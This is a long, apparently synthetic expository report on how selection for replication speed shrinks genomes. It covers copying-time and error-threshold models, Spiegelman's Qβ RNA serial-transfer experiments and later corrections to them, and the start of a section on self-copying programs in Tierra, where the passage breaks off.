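# Selection for replication speed and the shrinking of evolved replicators

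## Replicators and the time it takes to copy them

Selection for replication speed is the simplest form of natural selection. When copying speed is the only difference that matters, replicators that are quicker to copy come to outnumber slower ones. These populations tend to evolve towards smaller members, because a part that does not help with copying still takes time to copy, and a variant that has lost it multiplies faster. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues saw this in the 1960s in viral RNA that an enzyme was copying in a test tube, and programmers later found counterparts in self-copying computer programs and in self-reproducing patterns on a grid. In *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000) state that evolution in an "information-poor landscape" selects only for replication, and that genomes shrink.

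The arithmetic behind the rule is short. It also shows where the rule stops working, which is less obvious.

### The terms

Richard Dawkins, who brought the word "replicator" into general use, defined it as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". It is more useful here to define it slightly more narrowly, as anything that copying multiplies and whose variations reappear in the copies. A sheet of paper on a photocopier qualifies, since a smudge on the sheet turns up on copies of the copy. The photocopier comparison comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), which uses it to correct the common misreading that genes replicate themselves unaided. A strand of DNA on a glass slide does nothing. Genes need elaborate molecular machinery to be copied, much as a page needs the photocopier. A viral RNA molecule needs a replicase, an enzyme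 that copies RNA, and a self-copying program needs a processor to run it.

The genome is the sequence of symbols that the machinery copies. In RNA, a chain molecule closely related to DNA, the symbols are four kinds of chemical units called nucleotides. In a program they are instructions, and in a pattern on a grid they are the states of the grid's cells. A function is anything a replicator does besides getting itself copied, such as encoding the coat of a virus or solving a sum. A mutation is a change in the genome, usually a copying error. Point mutations swap one symbol for another, insertions add symbols, and deletions remove them.

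A digital organism is a self-copying program that mutates and competes with others inside a simulated computer. Much of the evidence comes from Avida, a software platform for such programs. LaBar and Adami (2016), in *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, describe how a program in Avida reserves memory for a daughter, copies its own instructions into that memory, and splits the daughter off. In their runs, the daughter then landed in a random cell of the world and overwrote any program there, regardless of how good it was. The copying step occasionally writes a random instruction instead of the one it just read, at a rate the experimenter sets. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) classes such runs as experiments much more than simulations, because the information has to move physically, line by line, from one place in computer memory to another.

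Jain and Krug (2006), in *Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes*, list several meanings of fitness: the chance of surviving to reproductive age, the replication rate of a microbe, and the execution speed of a digital organism. In this report, fitness means growth rate, or how fast a type multiplies when nothing limits it. For Avida, LaBar and Adami estimate fitness as "merit" divided by replication time, where merit determines a program's share of the processor. If every program gets the same share, selection can act only on replication time.

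### Copying time and growth rate

Suppose that making a copy takes a fixed overhead t0, whatever the length of the genome, plus the time needed to run through L symbols at v symbols per second. The copying time is then

T = t0 + L/v.

The overhead stands for such things as the time an enzyme needs to find and grip a molecule, or the steps a program spends on reserving memory and dividing. If each new copy goes straight into copying and nothing runs short, the population doubles every T seconds. Its growth rate is

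r = ln 2 / T,

where ln 2 is about 0.69, and a population of n grows to n·e^(rt) after t seconds. (Biologists use the same exponential formula for bacteria in rich broth, as *Constrained proteome allocation affects coexistence in models of competitive microbial communities* does to compare competing strains.) When a short type and a long type grow side by side, the ratio of short to long changes by the factor

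e^((r_short − r_long)·t) = 2^(t/T_short − t/T_long).

So a small difference in rates is enough, given time, because it compounds.

Suppose the machinery copies 40 symbols per second with an overhead of 60 seconds per copy, and the two genomes have 4,000 and 800 symbols. The long one takes 100 + 60 = 160 seconds to copy and the short one 20 + 60 = 80 seconds. In 20 minutes of exponential growth, the long type doubles 7.5 times and the short type 15 times, so the ratio of short to long rises by a factor of 2^7.5, or about 181. In serial transfer, an experimenter then moves a small sample into fresh medium and lets it grow again. The transfer doesn't change the ratio except by chance, though a very small sample could miss a rare type altogether. A short type that starts as one in a million makes up about 181 in a million after one round of growth and about 3% after two. After three rounds, it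 outnumbers the long type by about six to one.

Now raise the overhead to 6,000 seconds and change nothing else.

| Overhead t0 | Copying time, 4,000 symbols | Copying time, 800 symbols | Gain of the short type in 20 minutes | Time to draw level from one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 160 s | 80 s | 181-fold | 53 minutes |
| 6,000 s | 6,100 s | 6,020 s | 0.2% | 106 days |

Part of the contrast arises because everything is slower with the large overhead, where 20 minutes is only a fraction of one copying time. But the contrast remains when time is counted in generations of the long type. The short type, whose genome is a fifth as long in both cases, draws level after 20 generations with the small overhead and after about 1,500 with the large one.

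In the model, cutting one symbol raises the growth rate by a fraction of roughly 1/(v·t0 + L). The product v·t0 is the number of symbols the machinery could have copied during the overhead time, which is 2,400 in the fast case and 240,000 in the slow one. Length noticeably affects growth only when it is not tiny compared with v·t0. For the 4,000-symbol genome, cutting one symbol raises the growth rate by one part in 6,400 in the fast case and one part in 244,000 in the slow case. The overhead also limits how much shrinking can help. The short type takes 80 seconds per copy, and even a genome of length zero would take 60.

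In *Selective Pressures on Genomes in Molecular Evolution*, Ofria, Adami and Collier named this pressure compression selection. Copying each symbol lowers fitness, so selection favours copying fewer of them. They call the pressure "fundamental and unavoidable" but expect it to be weak where each symbol lowers fitness only slightly. The pressure has the same direction in the model, since a shorter genome is never slower to copy, other things being equal. But it may have no effect, because in a finite population chance also decides which replicators leave descendants. LaBar and Adami use the usual rule of thumb that selection acts reliably on a mutation only if it changes fitness by more than about 1/N in a population of N. By that rule, selection does not act reliably on the loss of one symbol in the slow case if the population is smaller than about 244,000. Ofria and colleagues worked with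 3,600 programs. In a population of that size, even in the fast case, chance would mostly decide the fate of single deletions, though selection would clearly favour the loss of a 100-symbol block, which raises fitness by about 1.6%.

All of this assumes exponential growth, which requires spare copying machinery. In *Characterization of Norovirus RNA replicase for in vitro amplification of RNA*, RNA increased linearly when a reaction started without an excess of enzyme over RNA. When growth is linear, shorter molecules can lose their advantage. If a few busy enzymes pick up molecules at random, each pick yields one copy whatever the molecule's length, so short and long types multiply in proportion to their numbers, and selection favors types that are better at binding an enzyme. Growth is also slower than exponential when copies stick to their templates and block further copying. This is called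 parabolic growth, and it slows common types most because they meet their own kind most often. *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold* reports that in simulations of parabolic growth, the great majority of types coexisted, provided the population was large and the differences in replication rate were small. *Gause's Principle and the Effect of Resource Partitioning on the Dynamical Coexistence* contrasts this with the standard model, in which only the fastest replicator and its mutants survive.

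### Fewer symbols, fewer errors

A short genome also offers fewer places for copying to go wrong. If the machinery miscopies each symbol with probability R, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect copy is

F = (1 − R)^L.

At R = 0.001, F is about 2% for 4,000 symbols and 50% for 700. Ofria and colleagues multiply F by the raw replication rate to get a genotype's true growth rate when every mutation is harmful. In the fast example above, the 800-symbol type makes copies twice as often as the 4,000-symbol type and copies 45% of them without error, so it produces perfect copies about 49 times as fast.

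That error rate is only an illustration, and it is probably far too high for the best-known RNA replicator. Jain and Krug's table gives 1.4 × 10^-3 errors per base for Qβ, the bacterial virus whose RNA Spiegelman used. García-Villada and Drake (2012), in *The Three Faces of Riboviral Spontaneous Mutation*, later measured the rate in living bacteria. They stopped the infection after a single cycle and used host cells that supplied the protein made by the gene under test, so that viruses with a damaged gene survived long enough to be counted. They found about 30 mutants among 7,517 isolates and estimated roughly 9.1 × 10^-6 substitutions per base copied, some 150 times lower than the older figure. For a genome of 4,217 nucleotides, that is about 0.04 errors per copy, so some 96% of copies are perfect. *Intra-Population Competition during Adaptation to Increased Temperature in an RNA Bacteriophage*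 gives a range of 10^-4 to 10^-6 for the whole virus family. At the measured Qβ rate, cutting a genome from 4,000 symbols to 800 raises the share of perfect copies only from 96% to 99%, a much smaller advantage than a doubling of speed. If the enzyme is about as accurate in a test tube as in a cell, most of the advantage of a shorter genome there must come from faster copying.

With less accurate copying machinery, the balance tips the other way. Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026), in *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, found an RNA molecule of 45 nucleotides that can copy RNA. It copies 94.1% of letters correctly, and 10.9% of the full-length complementary strands it made were perfect. The formula gives about 6%, but it assumes that errors are independent, which they may not be. Earlier RNA molecules that copy RNA had about 150 to 300 nucleotides.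 At the same accuracy per letter, a molecule of 200 nucleotides would be copied perfectly about five times in a million.

So far every error has counted as harmful. Many are neutral, and this changes who benefits from being short. Ofria and colleagues write ν for the fraction of mutations that leave replication unharmed, and replace F by

F_ν = (1 − R + νR)^L ≈ e^(−R·L·(1−ν)).

The quantity L·(1 − ν) is roughly the number of symbols that matter. Deleting dispensable sequence, meaning sequence whose loss does not reduce copying in the current environment, lowers L but raises the share of mutations that do harm, so the product does not change. Dispensable sequence therefore adds copying time but has almost no effect on accuracy. Replicators gain accuracy by having fewer essential symbols, either by packing the same functions more tightly or by losing some of them. A function that occupies k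 essential symbols and multiplies growth by 1 + b gives a net benefit after copying errors only if (1 + b)·(1 − R)^k is greater than 1. At R = 0.001, a function that needs 100 symbols has to raise growth by more than 10.5%.

Gupta, LaBar and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of genome size in asexual populations*, tested how the mutation rate affects genome size in Avida. They let 100 populations evolve for 200,000 generations at each of six point mutation rates, from 0.0025 to 0.1 per instruction. Higher rates tended to produce shorter final genomes (a rank correlation of −0.72). When they swapped the lowest and highest rates halfway through further runs, the long genomes began to shrink and the short ones began to grow. Ancestor and population size were the same throughout, so the mutation rate is the likely explanation. The populations with high mutation rates had fewer essential sites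 and fewer functions, and their genomes were dense, with single instructions serving several functions at once. A harmful mutation does more damage in such a genome, which adds to the pressure to stay small.

### The error threshold

Errors also put an upper limit on how much sequence selection can maintain. Nghe (2018), in *Selection dynamics in transient compartmentalization*, credits the result to the chemist Manfred Eigen in 1971, and Jain and Krug give an elementary derivation. Suppose one "master" sequence leaves W0 offspring for every one that any other sequence leaves. A fraction F of the master's offspring are perfect copies, and the rest join the crowd of mutants. Ignore the rare mutant that mutates back. If the master makes up a share x of the population, its share in the next generation is

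x' = W0·F·x / (W0·x + 1 − x).

When the master is rare, the denominator is close to 1, so each generation multiplies its share by W0·F. It can recover from rarity only if W0·F is greater than 1, and in that case it settles at the share (W0·F − 1)/(W0 − 1). Below that point the mutants swamp it, even though it is the fittest sequence around. Putting in F = (1 − R)^L and taking logarithms gives the maximum length:

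L_max ≈ ln W0 / R.

At R = 0.001, a twofold advantage over the mutants maintains about 690 symbols and a tenfold advantage about 2,300. The master would need a 55-fold advantage to maintain 4,000. Because the maximum length depends on the logarithm of the advantage, doubling the advantage adds only about 690 symbols, whereas halving the error rate doubles the maximum.

Jain and Krug point to evidence that RNA viruses have evolved to live close to this threshold. For Qβ, that interpretation depends heavily on the old error rate of 6.5 per genome copy, at which the master would need an advantage of several hundredfold. At García-Villada and Drake's rate of 0.04, an advantage of 4% is enough, and a twofold advantage would maintain a genome of some 76,000 nucleotides, about 18 times the real length.

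Nghe presents Eigen's result as the theory behind Spiegelman's shrinking RNA, but Eigen's result and the argument from copying time are separate claims. Jain and Krug keep the length of the sequence fixed, so at their threshold mutation scrambles the information in the sequence without shortening the molecules. The argument from copying time holds even if single symbols are copied with perfect accuracy, as long as deletions occasionally occur.

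The threshold also depends on assumptions about what mutations do. Walker (2017), in *Origins of Life*, objects that Eigen and his co-author Peter Schuster let every sequence in the population replicate, when most random sequences are inert, and notes that models with lethal mutations show no threshold. (If all its mutants are dead, the master sequence has no competitors, though it can still die out.) Neutral mutations raise the maximum length because R(1 − ν) replaces R, so the maximum doubles if half of all mutations are harmless. Jain and Krug show that the threshold also disappears when each additional error reduces fitness by the same factor. It appears when the first few errors do most of the damage, because selection then does little to return a population that has moved off the fitness peak.

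Gianni and colleagues measured the effects of nearly all single and double mutations in their 45-nucleotide molecule and fed the results into a model. At the molecule's present copying accuracy, active variants would make up less than 0.5% of the population. At 97.4% accuracy, which a larger RNA copier has reached, they would make up about 12%. The molecule takes 72 days to reach a yield of about 0.2%, so nobody has yet watched such a population evolve.

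### When a genome shrinks

Selection for replication speed can shorten a genome only if longer genomes take longer to copy. Extra length adds proportionally little time when the overhead dominates, as in the 6,000-second example. It also adds less time when several machines copy different stretches of one genome at once, because the longest stretch then determines the copying time. *Eukaryotes evade information storage-replication rate trade-off with endosymbiont assistance* (2025) includes this effect in a model of genome length by using the longest stretch as a fraction of the whole genome. In a digital world, the experimenter can remove the delay altogether by giving each program processor time in proportion to its length.

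Shorter variants also have to arise and work. In LaBar and Adami's standard runs, single-instruction deletions and insertions each occurred at a rate of 0.005 per division. Larger changes came from programs that divided unevenly, and most of those changes killed both halves. Deletions can occur even when the experimenter allows only point mutations. *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"* describes how a damaged copying routine leaves out chunks of the genome, inserts others, or doubles the whole genome. The software permits no genome shorter than 8 instructions. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) reports a search through a billion random Avida programs at each of several lengths, which found six self-copiers with 8 instructions.

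Finally, the lost part must be one that copying does not need in the present environment. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* calls the shrinking of RNA in a test tube less trivial than it looks, because a mutant that loses the region the enzyme recognises is short but never copied again. How much else can be lost depends on the environment. A virus needs the gene for its coat when it must travel between cells, but not when a pipette carries its RNA to the next tube. Walker describes compression selection as a genome's loss of information that no longer matters once the replicator's surroundings become simpler.

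*Fold or die* (2012) describes an experiment that selected short DNA sequences for how they fold as well as how fast they are copied. The ancestor had 107 base pairs. Each cycle included a copying reaction, in which shorter sequences are copied faster, and a selection step based on folding, in which they may do worse. Sequences shorter than the ancestor dominated the final populations. However, longer ones were common among the intermediate molecules whose descendants lasted to the end, and the mix of long and short differed with the selection regime. The paper interprets this as evidence that the "tyranny of short motifs" depends on how strong the selection is.

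### Three meanings of "smaller"

Accounts of shrinking replicators often conflate a shorter genome, a lost function and a shorter copying time. These mostly occurred together in the classic experiments, but any of them can occur alone.

A genome can get shorter with no loss of function. The standard Avida ancestor has 100 instructions, 85 of them padding. LaBar and Adami removed the padding before their experiments, and the remaining 15 instructions copied themselves as before. A shorter genome doesn't always replicate much faster, however. With an overhead of 6,000 seconds, the genome one-fifth as long replicates only 1.3% faster.

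The time per copy can also fall while the length stays the same. *Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators* (2015) describes two ways for an Avida program to copy itself. It can run through its entire genome repeatedly, executing a single copy instruction once per pass, or it can repeat a "copy loop" of a few instructions. For a genome of 100 instructions, the first method takes about 100 steps per symbol and 10,000 per copy, while a loop of five instructions takes about 500 steps per copy. The loop therefore makes copying about 20 times faster without shortening the genome. The method also affects how much time a program saves by shrinking. If it runs through its whole genome for each symbol, copying time grows with the square of the length, so losing half the genome cuts the time to a quarter. With a copy loop of fixed size, the same loss cuts the time at most in half.

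A program can also lose a function without changing its length or copying time. If a point mutation breaks the code for a calculation that is no longer rewarded, the program still has 4,000 symbols and still takes 160 seconds to copy. Such mutations accumulate because selection no longer removes them, and they would do so even if copying were instantaneous. Selection for speed matters only later, when a deletion removes the unused code and the shorter program starts to outreproduce the others.

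## RNA that shrank in the test tube

Spiegelman's RNA came from Qβ, a virus that infects the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. García-Villada and Drake describe the virus's genome as a single strand of 4,217 nucleotides with three genes. One encodes the protein the virus uses to attach to a bacterium and later burst it, another the coat, and the third part of the replicase. The rest comes from the host. *Structures and Functions of Qβ Replicase* lists three bacterial proteins in the complete enzyme, all of which the bacterium otherwise uses to make its own proteins.

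Qβ replicase copies Qβ RNA and very little else. According to the National Library of Medicine's *RNA Replicase and Spiegelman's "Little Monster," 1961-1969*, Spiegelman expected viral replicases to be this specific because the virus injects one strand of RNA into a cell that already contains around 10,000 free RNA molecules. An enzyme that copied any RNA would rarely copy the virus's.

Inside a bacterium, the cell's protein-making machinery must be able to read the viral RNA's genes, the replicase must recognise the RNA, and the coat protein must enclose it. In the test tube, the experimenter supplies purified replicase, the four building blocks of RNA and some salts. The RNA has no cell to enter, so it does not need the genes for attachment and coat. It also does not need the replicase gene, because the enzyme is already there and nothing in the tube could translate the gene.

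Spiegelman first used serial transfer in 1965 to prove that RNA made in a test tube could infect bacteria. He moved a little of the product into fresh medium fifteen times so that almost none of the original viral RNA remained. The RNA in the last tube still produced viruses. Two years later his group used the same procedure to select for faster replication.

### Seventy-four transfers

Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, asked what would happen to RNA molecules selected only for how fast they multiplied. They put 0.2 micrograms of Qβ RNA into 0.25 millilitres of medium with 40 micrograms of replicase and kept it at 35 °C for 20 minutes. Then they moved 0.02 millilitres to a fresh tube, repeating this for a total of 74 transfers. As the RNA replicated faster, they shortened the incubation, eventually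 to five minutes, so that the molecules completed first would keep their advantage.

Each transfer diluted the RNA 12.5-fold, so any type that multiplied less than that between transfers became rarer from tube to tube. A 12.5-fold increase is about 3.6 doublings, so in the five-minute rounds a type had to double every 82 seconds on average to maintain its numbers. After about ten transfers, dilution had probably removed all of the original strands from the tube. The whole experiment involved less than 14 hours of copying.

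Mills and colleagues froze samples during the experiment, which preserved a record of the RNA at different stages. To compare sizes, they grew more RNA from seven samples and spun it in a centrifuge. The S values in the table measure how fast a molecule sinks. Larger molecules of the same kind sink faster, though S is not proportional to length.

| Transfers | Minutes per round | RNA found |
|---|---|---|
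| 0–13 | 20 | 28S at first (the full viral RNA); by the ninth transfer mostly 20S, with some 15S |
| 14–29 | 15 | Much the same at the 15th transfer |
| 30–38 | 10 | Mostly 15S at the 30th transfer, with some 14S; a single peak by the 38th |
| 39–52 | 7 | No sample analysed |
| 53–74 | 5 | A single peak, down to about 12S at the end |

The RNA stopped producing viruses after the fourth transfer, before the size measurements showed any shrinking. The rate of synthesis rose sharply between the eighth and ninth transfers, and by the ninth the full-length RNA was gone. The early loss of infectivity makes sense, since damage to any one of the three genes can cause it. But the 1965 RNA had stayed infectious through fifteen transfers, and the 1967 paper does not explain the difference.

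By the end, 83% of the genome had disappeared. The remaining sequence was not a random sample of the original, since the share of guanine, one of the four bases, had risen from about 23% to nearly 29%. The right length alone does not make an RNA molecule a replicator, because random fragments of Qβ RNA cannot complete a round of copying.

### The fifteenfold gain

Mills and colleagues compared the final variant with the original RNA in reactions that contained more template than the enzyme could handle at once. The variant's RNA accumulated 2.6 times as fast by mass. Since each molecule was only 17% as long, the number of new molecules rose by a factor of

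2.6 / 0.17 ≈ 15.

Shortening alone doesn't account for the factor of 2.6. If the replicase had kept joining nucleotides at its old pace, the mass produced per minute would have stayed the same, and the number of molecules would have risen by a factor of 1/0.17, or about 5.9. A fixed overhead per copy, as in the copying-time model, would have made the gain smaller. Mills and colleagues inferred that the variant also interacted more efficiently with the replicase. The delay before synthesis reached its steady rate had also fallen, from six minutes to one and a half.

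Later work on the enzyme suggests where such an improvement could lie. Eigen and Gardiner (1984), in *Evolutionary Molecular Engineering Based on RNA Replication*, divide the copying cycle into steps. The replicase binds a template, builds the complementary strand and releases it quickly. It then remains attached to the old template for some time before it can start again. Write kE for the rate at which an enzyme on a template completes a strand, and kD for the rate at which it then releases the template. When free enzyme is plentiful, the RNA grows exponentially at the rate

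κ = (kD/2)·(√(1 + 4kE/kD) − 1).

When every enzyme is occupied, growth is linear and each enzyme makes

ρ = kE·kD/(kE + kD)

strands per second. If building the strand is the slow step, both expressions come close to kE and length matters in full. If releasing the template is much slower, κ is roughly √(kE·kD) and ρ is roughly kD. A molecule one-fifth as long then grows only about √5, or 2.2, times as fast in the exponential phase, and hardly any faster in the linear phase.

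Release seems to be the slow step for small RNAs. Biebricher (2007), in *Mutation, Competition and Selection as Measured with Small RNA Molecules*, gives κ = 0.0192 and ρ = 0.00637 per second for MNV-11, an RNA of 86 nucleotides. With these rates, the two formulas give about 14 seconds to build the strand and 143 seconds to release the template. If the shorter version still worked, halving this RNA's length would raise its growth rate by about 50% in the exponential phase but only 5% in the linear phase.

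The rates for MNV-11 may not hold for longer RNA. If they did, and the time to build a copy were proportional to its length, shortening the RNA from 4,217 nucleotides to about 500 would raise output from a saturated enzyme less than fourfold. Mills and colleagues measured a fifteenfold increase under saturation. Faster release of the template could plausibly explain much of the extra gain, though their data do not isolate its effect.

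### About 500 nucleotides, not 218

Popular accounts usually give the final molecule's length as 218 or 220 nucleotides. *Spiegelman's Monster*, a short item from the research network NCCR RNA & Disease, describes the RNA shrinking from 4,500 nucleotides to 220. That would be a 95% loss, which does not match the 83% in the original paper.

Mills and colleagues estimated the variant's mass at about 170,000 daltons by comparing how fast it moved through a gel with the speeds of seven RNAs of known size. A nucleotide in an RNA chain weighs about 320 to 330 daltons on average, which makes the variant a little over 500 nucleotides long. Two years later, Levisohn and Spiegelman (1969), in *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules*, put its length at 550 nucleotides.

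| Account | Starting length | Final length |
|---|---|---|
| Mills and colleagues | Not given in nucleotides | About 500, from the mass |
| Levisohn and Spiegelman | 3,600 | 550 |
| National Library of Medicine | 3,300 | 470 |
| NCCR RNA & Disease | 4,500 | 220 |

The early estimates of the starting length all differ from the 4,217 nucleotides now known, which also affects the famous percentage. A variant of 170,000 daltons is 17% of the original only if the whole genome weighs a million daltons, but 4,217 nucleotides weigh nearly 1.4 million. If the variant's mass is right, the RNA lost about 88% of its length, and the gain in new molecules per minute was closer to 21-fold than 15-fold.

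The figure of 218 most likely belongs to another molecule, "midivariant" RNA or MDV-1, which Spiegelman's group described in 1972 and sequenced in 1973. According to Biebricher, the group was looking for RNAs short enough for sequencing to reveal each genetic change. *Evidence for De Novo Production of Self-Replicating and Environmentally Adapted RNA Structures* (Sumper and Luce, 1975) cites the sequenced RNA of 218 nucleotides as an example of RNA that appears when Qβ replicase and the building blocks are left together without an added template. On that account, MDV-1 was not a shortened viral RNA. Eigen and Gardiner instead count the RNAs that Spiegelman's group studied in detail among the descendants of viral RNA, and cite a 1974 study of MDV-1 as an example. Either way, MDV-1 was not the RNA that Mills and colleagues had at their 74th transfer.

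Researchers disagreed about how RNA could appear without a template. The obvious explanation was contamination, since a few stray strands in the enzyme preparation would be enough. Sumper and Luce purified the enzyme until fewer than one in a million deliberately added RNA strands stayed with it, and RNA still appeared. They then lowered the concentration of building blocks. At the lowest level, no RNA appeared in 15 hours unless they added some, but about five added strands were enough to start synthesis, so any contaminating strands should have multiplied too. Sumper and Luce concluded that the enzyme had been joining nucleotides without a template until it made a sequence it could copy. Biebricher, who worked on the same problem, reports that this untemplated synthesis is about 100,000 times slower than ordinary copying and produces different RNAs each time.

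The effect may occur only with certain enzymes. *In vitro characterisation of the MS2 RNA polymerase complex reveals host factors* (2022) compared Qβ replicase with the replicase of a related virus, MS2. Without added template, the Qβ enzyme produced RNA after five to ten minutes, while the MS2 enzyme had produced none after 75 minutes.

### The same result with other enzymes

The contamination problem also casts some doubt on the 1967 experiment. Biebricher points out that the early enzyme preparations contained some RNA. He also finds it strange that separate evolution experiments ended with physically indistinguishable RNAs, since rare chance deletions should have led to different results. Even one stray strand of a faster-replicating RNA could take over. In his example, a strand of an RNA that grows ten times as fast multiplies ten-billion-fold while the slow RNA multiplies tenfold.

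In 1967, Mills and colleagues measured the RNA's size and composition but not its sequence, so they could not trace whether the short RNA descended from the Qβ RNA or from a stray short RNA that displaced it. If a stray RNA took over, the result would show only that faster-replicating RNAs outcompete slower ones, not that a genome shrinks. The gradual fall from 28S through 20S and 15S to 12S looks more like a series of deletions than a takeover by one contaminant.

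Better evidence on this point came thirty years later, in 1997, when Frank Oehlenschläger and Manfred Eigen published a repetition that used no Qβ RNA and no Qβ replicase. They started with a 220-base segment of the genome of HIV, the virus that causes AIDS. An HIV enzyme copied the RNA into DNA, and an enzyme from another bacterial virus, T7, copied the DNA back into RNA. After only two transfers, two much shorter RNAs had appeared, of 48 and 54 bases, and they displaced the original over the next thirty transfers. Sequencing supported the view that both had arisen independently by deletion from the 220-base RNA. The HIV enzyme probably caused the deletions by jumping from one place on its template to another and skipping the part in between.

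Oehlenschläger and Eigen also controlled the conditions better. Their apparatus measured the RNA concentration from the glow of a dye, and they made each transfer at the end of the exponential phase, while enzymes and building blocks were still in large excess. Growth rate alone therefore determined which type took over.

The RNAs of 48 and 54 bases came from a separate experiment that started with a 220-base piece of HIV RNA. In some retellings, Eigen instead produced them by shrinking Spiegelman's 218-nucleotide RNA further. The similar lengths of the two RNAs probably encourage this mistake.

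### Variants selected under scarcity and inhibitors

Biebricher recalls that some scientists mocked the 1967 experiment as "a search for the best carcass", because it began with an RNA that could do several things and ended with one that could only replicate. Levisohn and Spiegelman's experiments partly answered this criticism. They still copied RNA in a test tube but made copying harder in particular ways, and the RNA improved without getting noticeably shorter.

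Their comparison strain, V-2, had come from Qβ RNA after 17 transfers in ordinary medium. It was already better than the 1967 variant, producing measurable RNA within 15 minutes from less than a three-hundredth of the starting amount, a difference of about eight doublings. They then cut the supply of CTP, the building block that carries the base cytosine, from 100 units to 2. Ten transfers from Qβ RNA produced a variant called V-4, and 40 more at 1 unit of CTP produced V-6. At 1 unit, V-2 doubled every 1.81 minutes, V-4 every 1.41 and V-6 every 1.16.

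V-6 had not adapted to scarce cytosine by becoming measurably shorter or containing measurably less of it. It was the same length as V-2, and cytosine made up 24.8% of both. V-4 and V-6 also outgrew V-2 when any of the other three building blocks was scarce. Levisohn and Spiegelman suggested that small changes in sequence had altered how the RNA folded, and that the new folding affected how well the enzyme used scarce building blocks. They had not yet sequenced the variants, so this remained a guess.

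They also selected for resistance to tubercidin, a compound that resembles one of RNA's normal components and slows copying. With tubercidin present, the resistant variant, V-9, doubled every 2.0 minutes, while its ancestor took 4.1 minutes. Without it, both doubled every minute, so V-9 was not faster in general. The enzyme built about as much tubercidin into V-9 as into its ancestor, so V-9 was not better at keeping the compound out either.

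Selection with ethidium bromide, a dye that slips between paired bases and disturbs the folding of RNA, gave a similar result. Saffhill and colleagues selected resistant variants of Qβ RNA in 1970. Four years later, Spiegelman's group did the same with MDV-1 and could identify the changes because its sequence was known. *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* (2016) reports three point mutations after 25 transfers. Biebricher adds that one was already present in the starting population and that the others arose in the seventh and twelfth transfers. Point mutations don't change length, so none of this adaptation came from shrinking.

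These experiments are consistent with the one from 1967, because V-2 and V-4 also came from the full viral RNA and had lost most of it. Once the dispensable sequence was gone, shortening the molecule was no longer the easiest way to improve it, and selection acted on how the RNA folded and interacted with the enzyme.

### What sets the minimum size

An RNA can't shrink indefinitely, partly because the enzyme has to recognise it. Biebricher compared many small RNAs that Qβ replicase copies and found that the only sequences they all shared were at the ends, with two or three guanines at the start and CCA at the finish. They also folded in a similar way. The beginning of each strand pairs with a nearby stretch to form a stem, and the far end stays unpaired. Both complementary strands need this shape, because the enzyme makes each from the other.

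The stem probably keeps the two strands apart. During copying, the new strand is paired with its template, and if the two stay paired or pair up again later, the enzyme can copy neither. A new strand whose front end folds up quickly is less likely to stick to the template. Biebricher's group designed RNAs with the right ends and folds, but the enzyme barely copied them. After long incubation, mutants appeared that the enzyme copied well, some with only two or three changed bases, so there are further requirements that nobody had identified.

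An RNA can also be too short to replicate quickly. The first RNAs to appear in template-free reactions mostly have 25 to 40 nucleotides, and Qβ replicase copies them slowly. In later transfers these RNAs became faster and, in nearly all cases, longer, as sections were duplicated or the complement of a section was inserted. Selection for replication speed therefore lengthened these tiny RNAs, although it had shortened the viral RNA. The fastest length for this enzyme lies somewhere in between, and releasing the template takes so long that removing the last few nucleotides saves little time.

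The length that selection favors depends on the conditions. Biebricher found that in very salty medium, with transfers late in the linear phase, an RNA of 135 nucleotides repeatedly replaced the 86-nucleotide MNV-11. He also describes a simulated competition between MNV-11 and the much longer MDV-1. MNV-11 multiplies faster and at first takes most of the enzyme. Once free enzyme runs short, MDV-1 displaces MNV-11 from much of the enzyme because MDV-1 binds faster, and the two end up coexisting.

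## Self-copying machine code in Tierra

Tierra is a simulated computer that the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990 to run self-copying programs. A number in its settings file determines how much a program gains by being short, whereas chemistry determines this for replicators in a test tube. Ray started from the same 80-instruction program under settings that favoured short programs, long programs or neither. Its descendants ranged from 22 instructions to more than 23,000, depending on the setting.

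### A program that measures itself

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, describes the ancestor as a minimal self-copier that he wrote while debugging the simulator. It only reproduces, so unlike the Qβ RNA, which entered the test tube with three genes that were useless there, it had no other functions to lose. Its descendants could shrink only by dropping padding or by doing the same job with less code, and there was little padding to drop. The simulator's manual, Virtual Life's *Tierra.doc 17-3-98 documentation for the Tierra Simulator* (1998), lists a later hand-written version of the ancestor that still has 73 instructions after some junk was removed.

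Tierra's machine language has 32 instructions, two of which do nothing when the processor reaches them. Programs build labels from these two, written 0 and 1. A jump followed by the search pattern 0001 sends the processor to the nearest place in memory that holds the opposite pattern, 1110. Labels and search patterns take up 48 of the ancestor's 80 instructions.

To reproduce, the ancestor finds the labels at its beginning (1111) and end (1110). It subtracts one address from the other to get its length and requests a block of memory of that length. Then it copies itself into the block one instruction at a time. A final instruction transfers the block to the daughter, which receives its own processor.

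The ancestor takes 839 processor cycles (executed instructions) to make its first copy. Later copies take 813, because the program does not measure itself again. According to Ray (1995), in *Evolutionary Optimization*, the ancestor's copying loop uses 10 cycles for each instruction it copies. Copying its 80 instructions therefore takes 800 of the 813 cycles, and this number grows with the program's length. The other 13 cycles are fixed overhead.

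All the programs share one stretch of memory, usually with room for 60,000 instructions. They take turns running in a circular queue, which Ray calls the slicer, for a set number of cycles each. After about 400,000 cycles, the memory is 80% full and holds around 375 programs. From then on, a routine called the reaper frees space by removing programs from the top of another queue. New programs enter this queue at the bottom and rise as those above them die. A program that causes an error generally moves up a place, so old and faulty programs tend to die first. The system doesn't reward programs for any task other than reproducing.

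### Mutations that shorten a program

Much of the variation comes from random bit flips. Ray usually set them to occur about once in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, with a lower background rate across the whole memory. A flipped bit turns one instruction into another without inserting or deleting any, so it does not directly change a program's length. But a mother program calculates the length of its daughter, and a mutation can corrupt that calculation.

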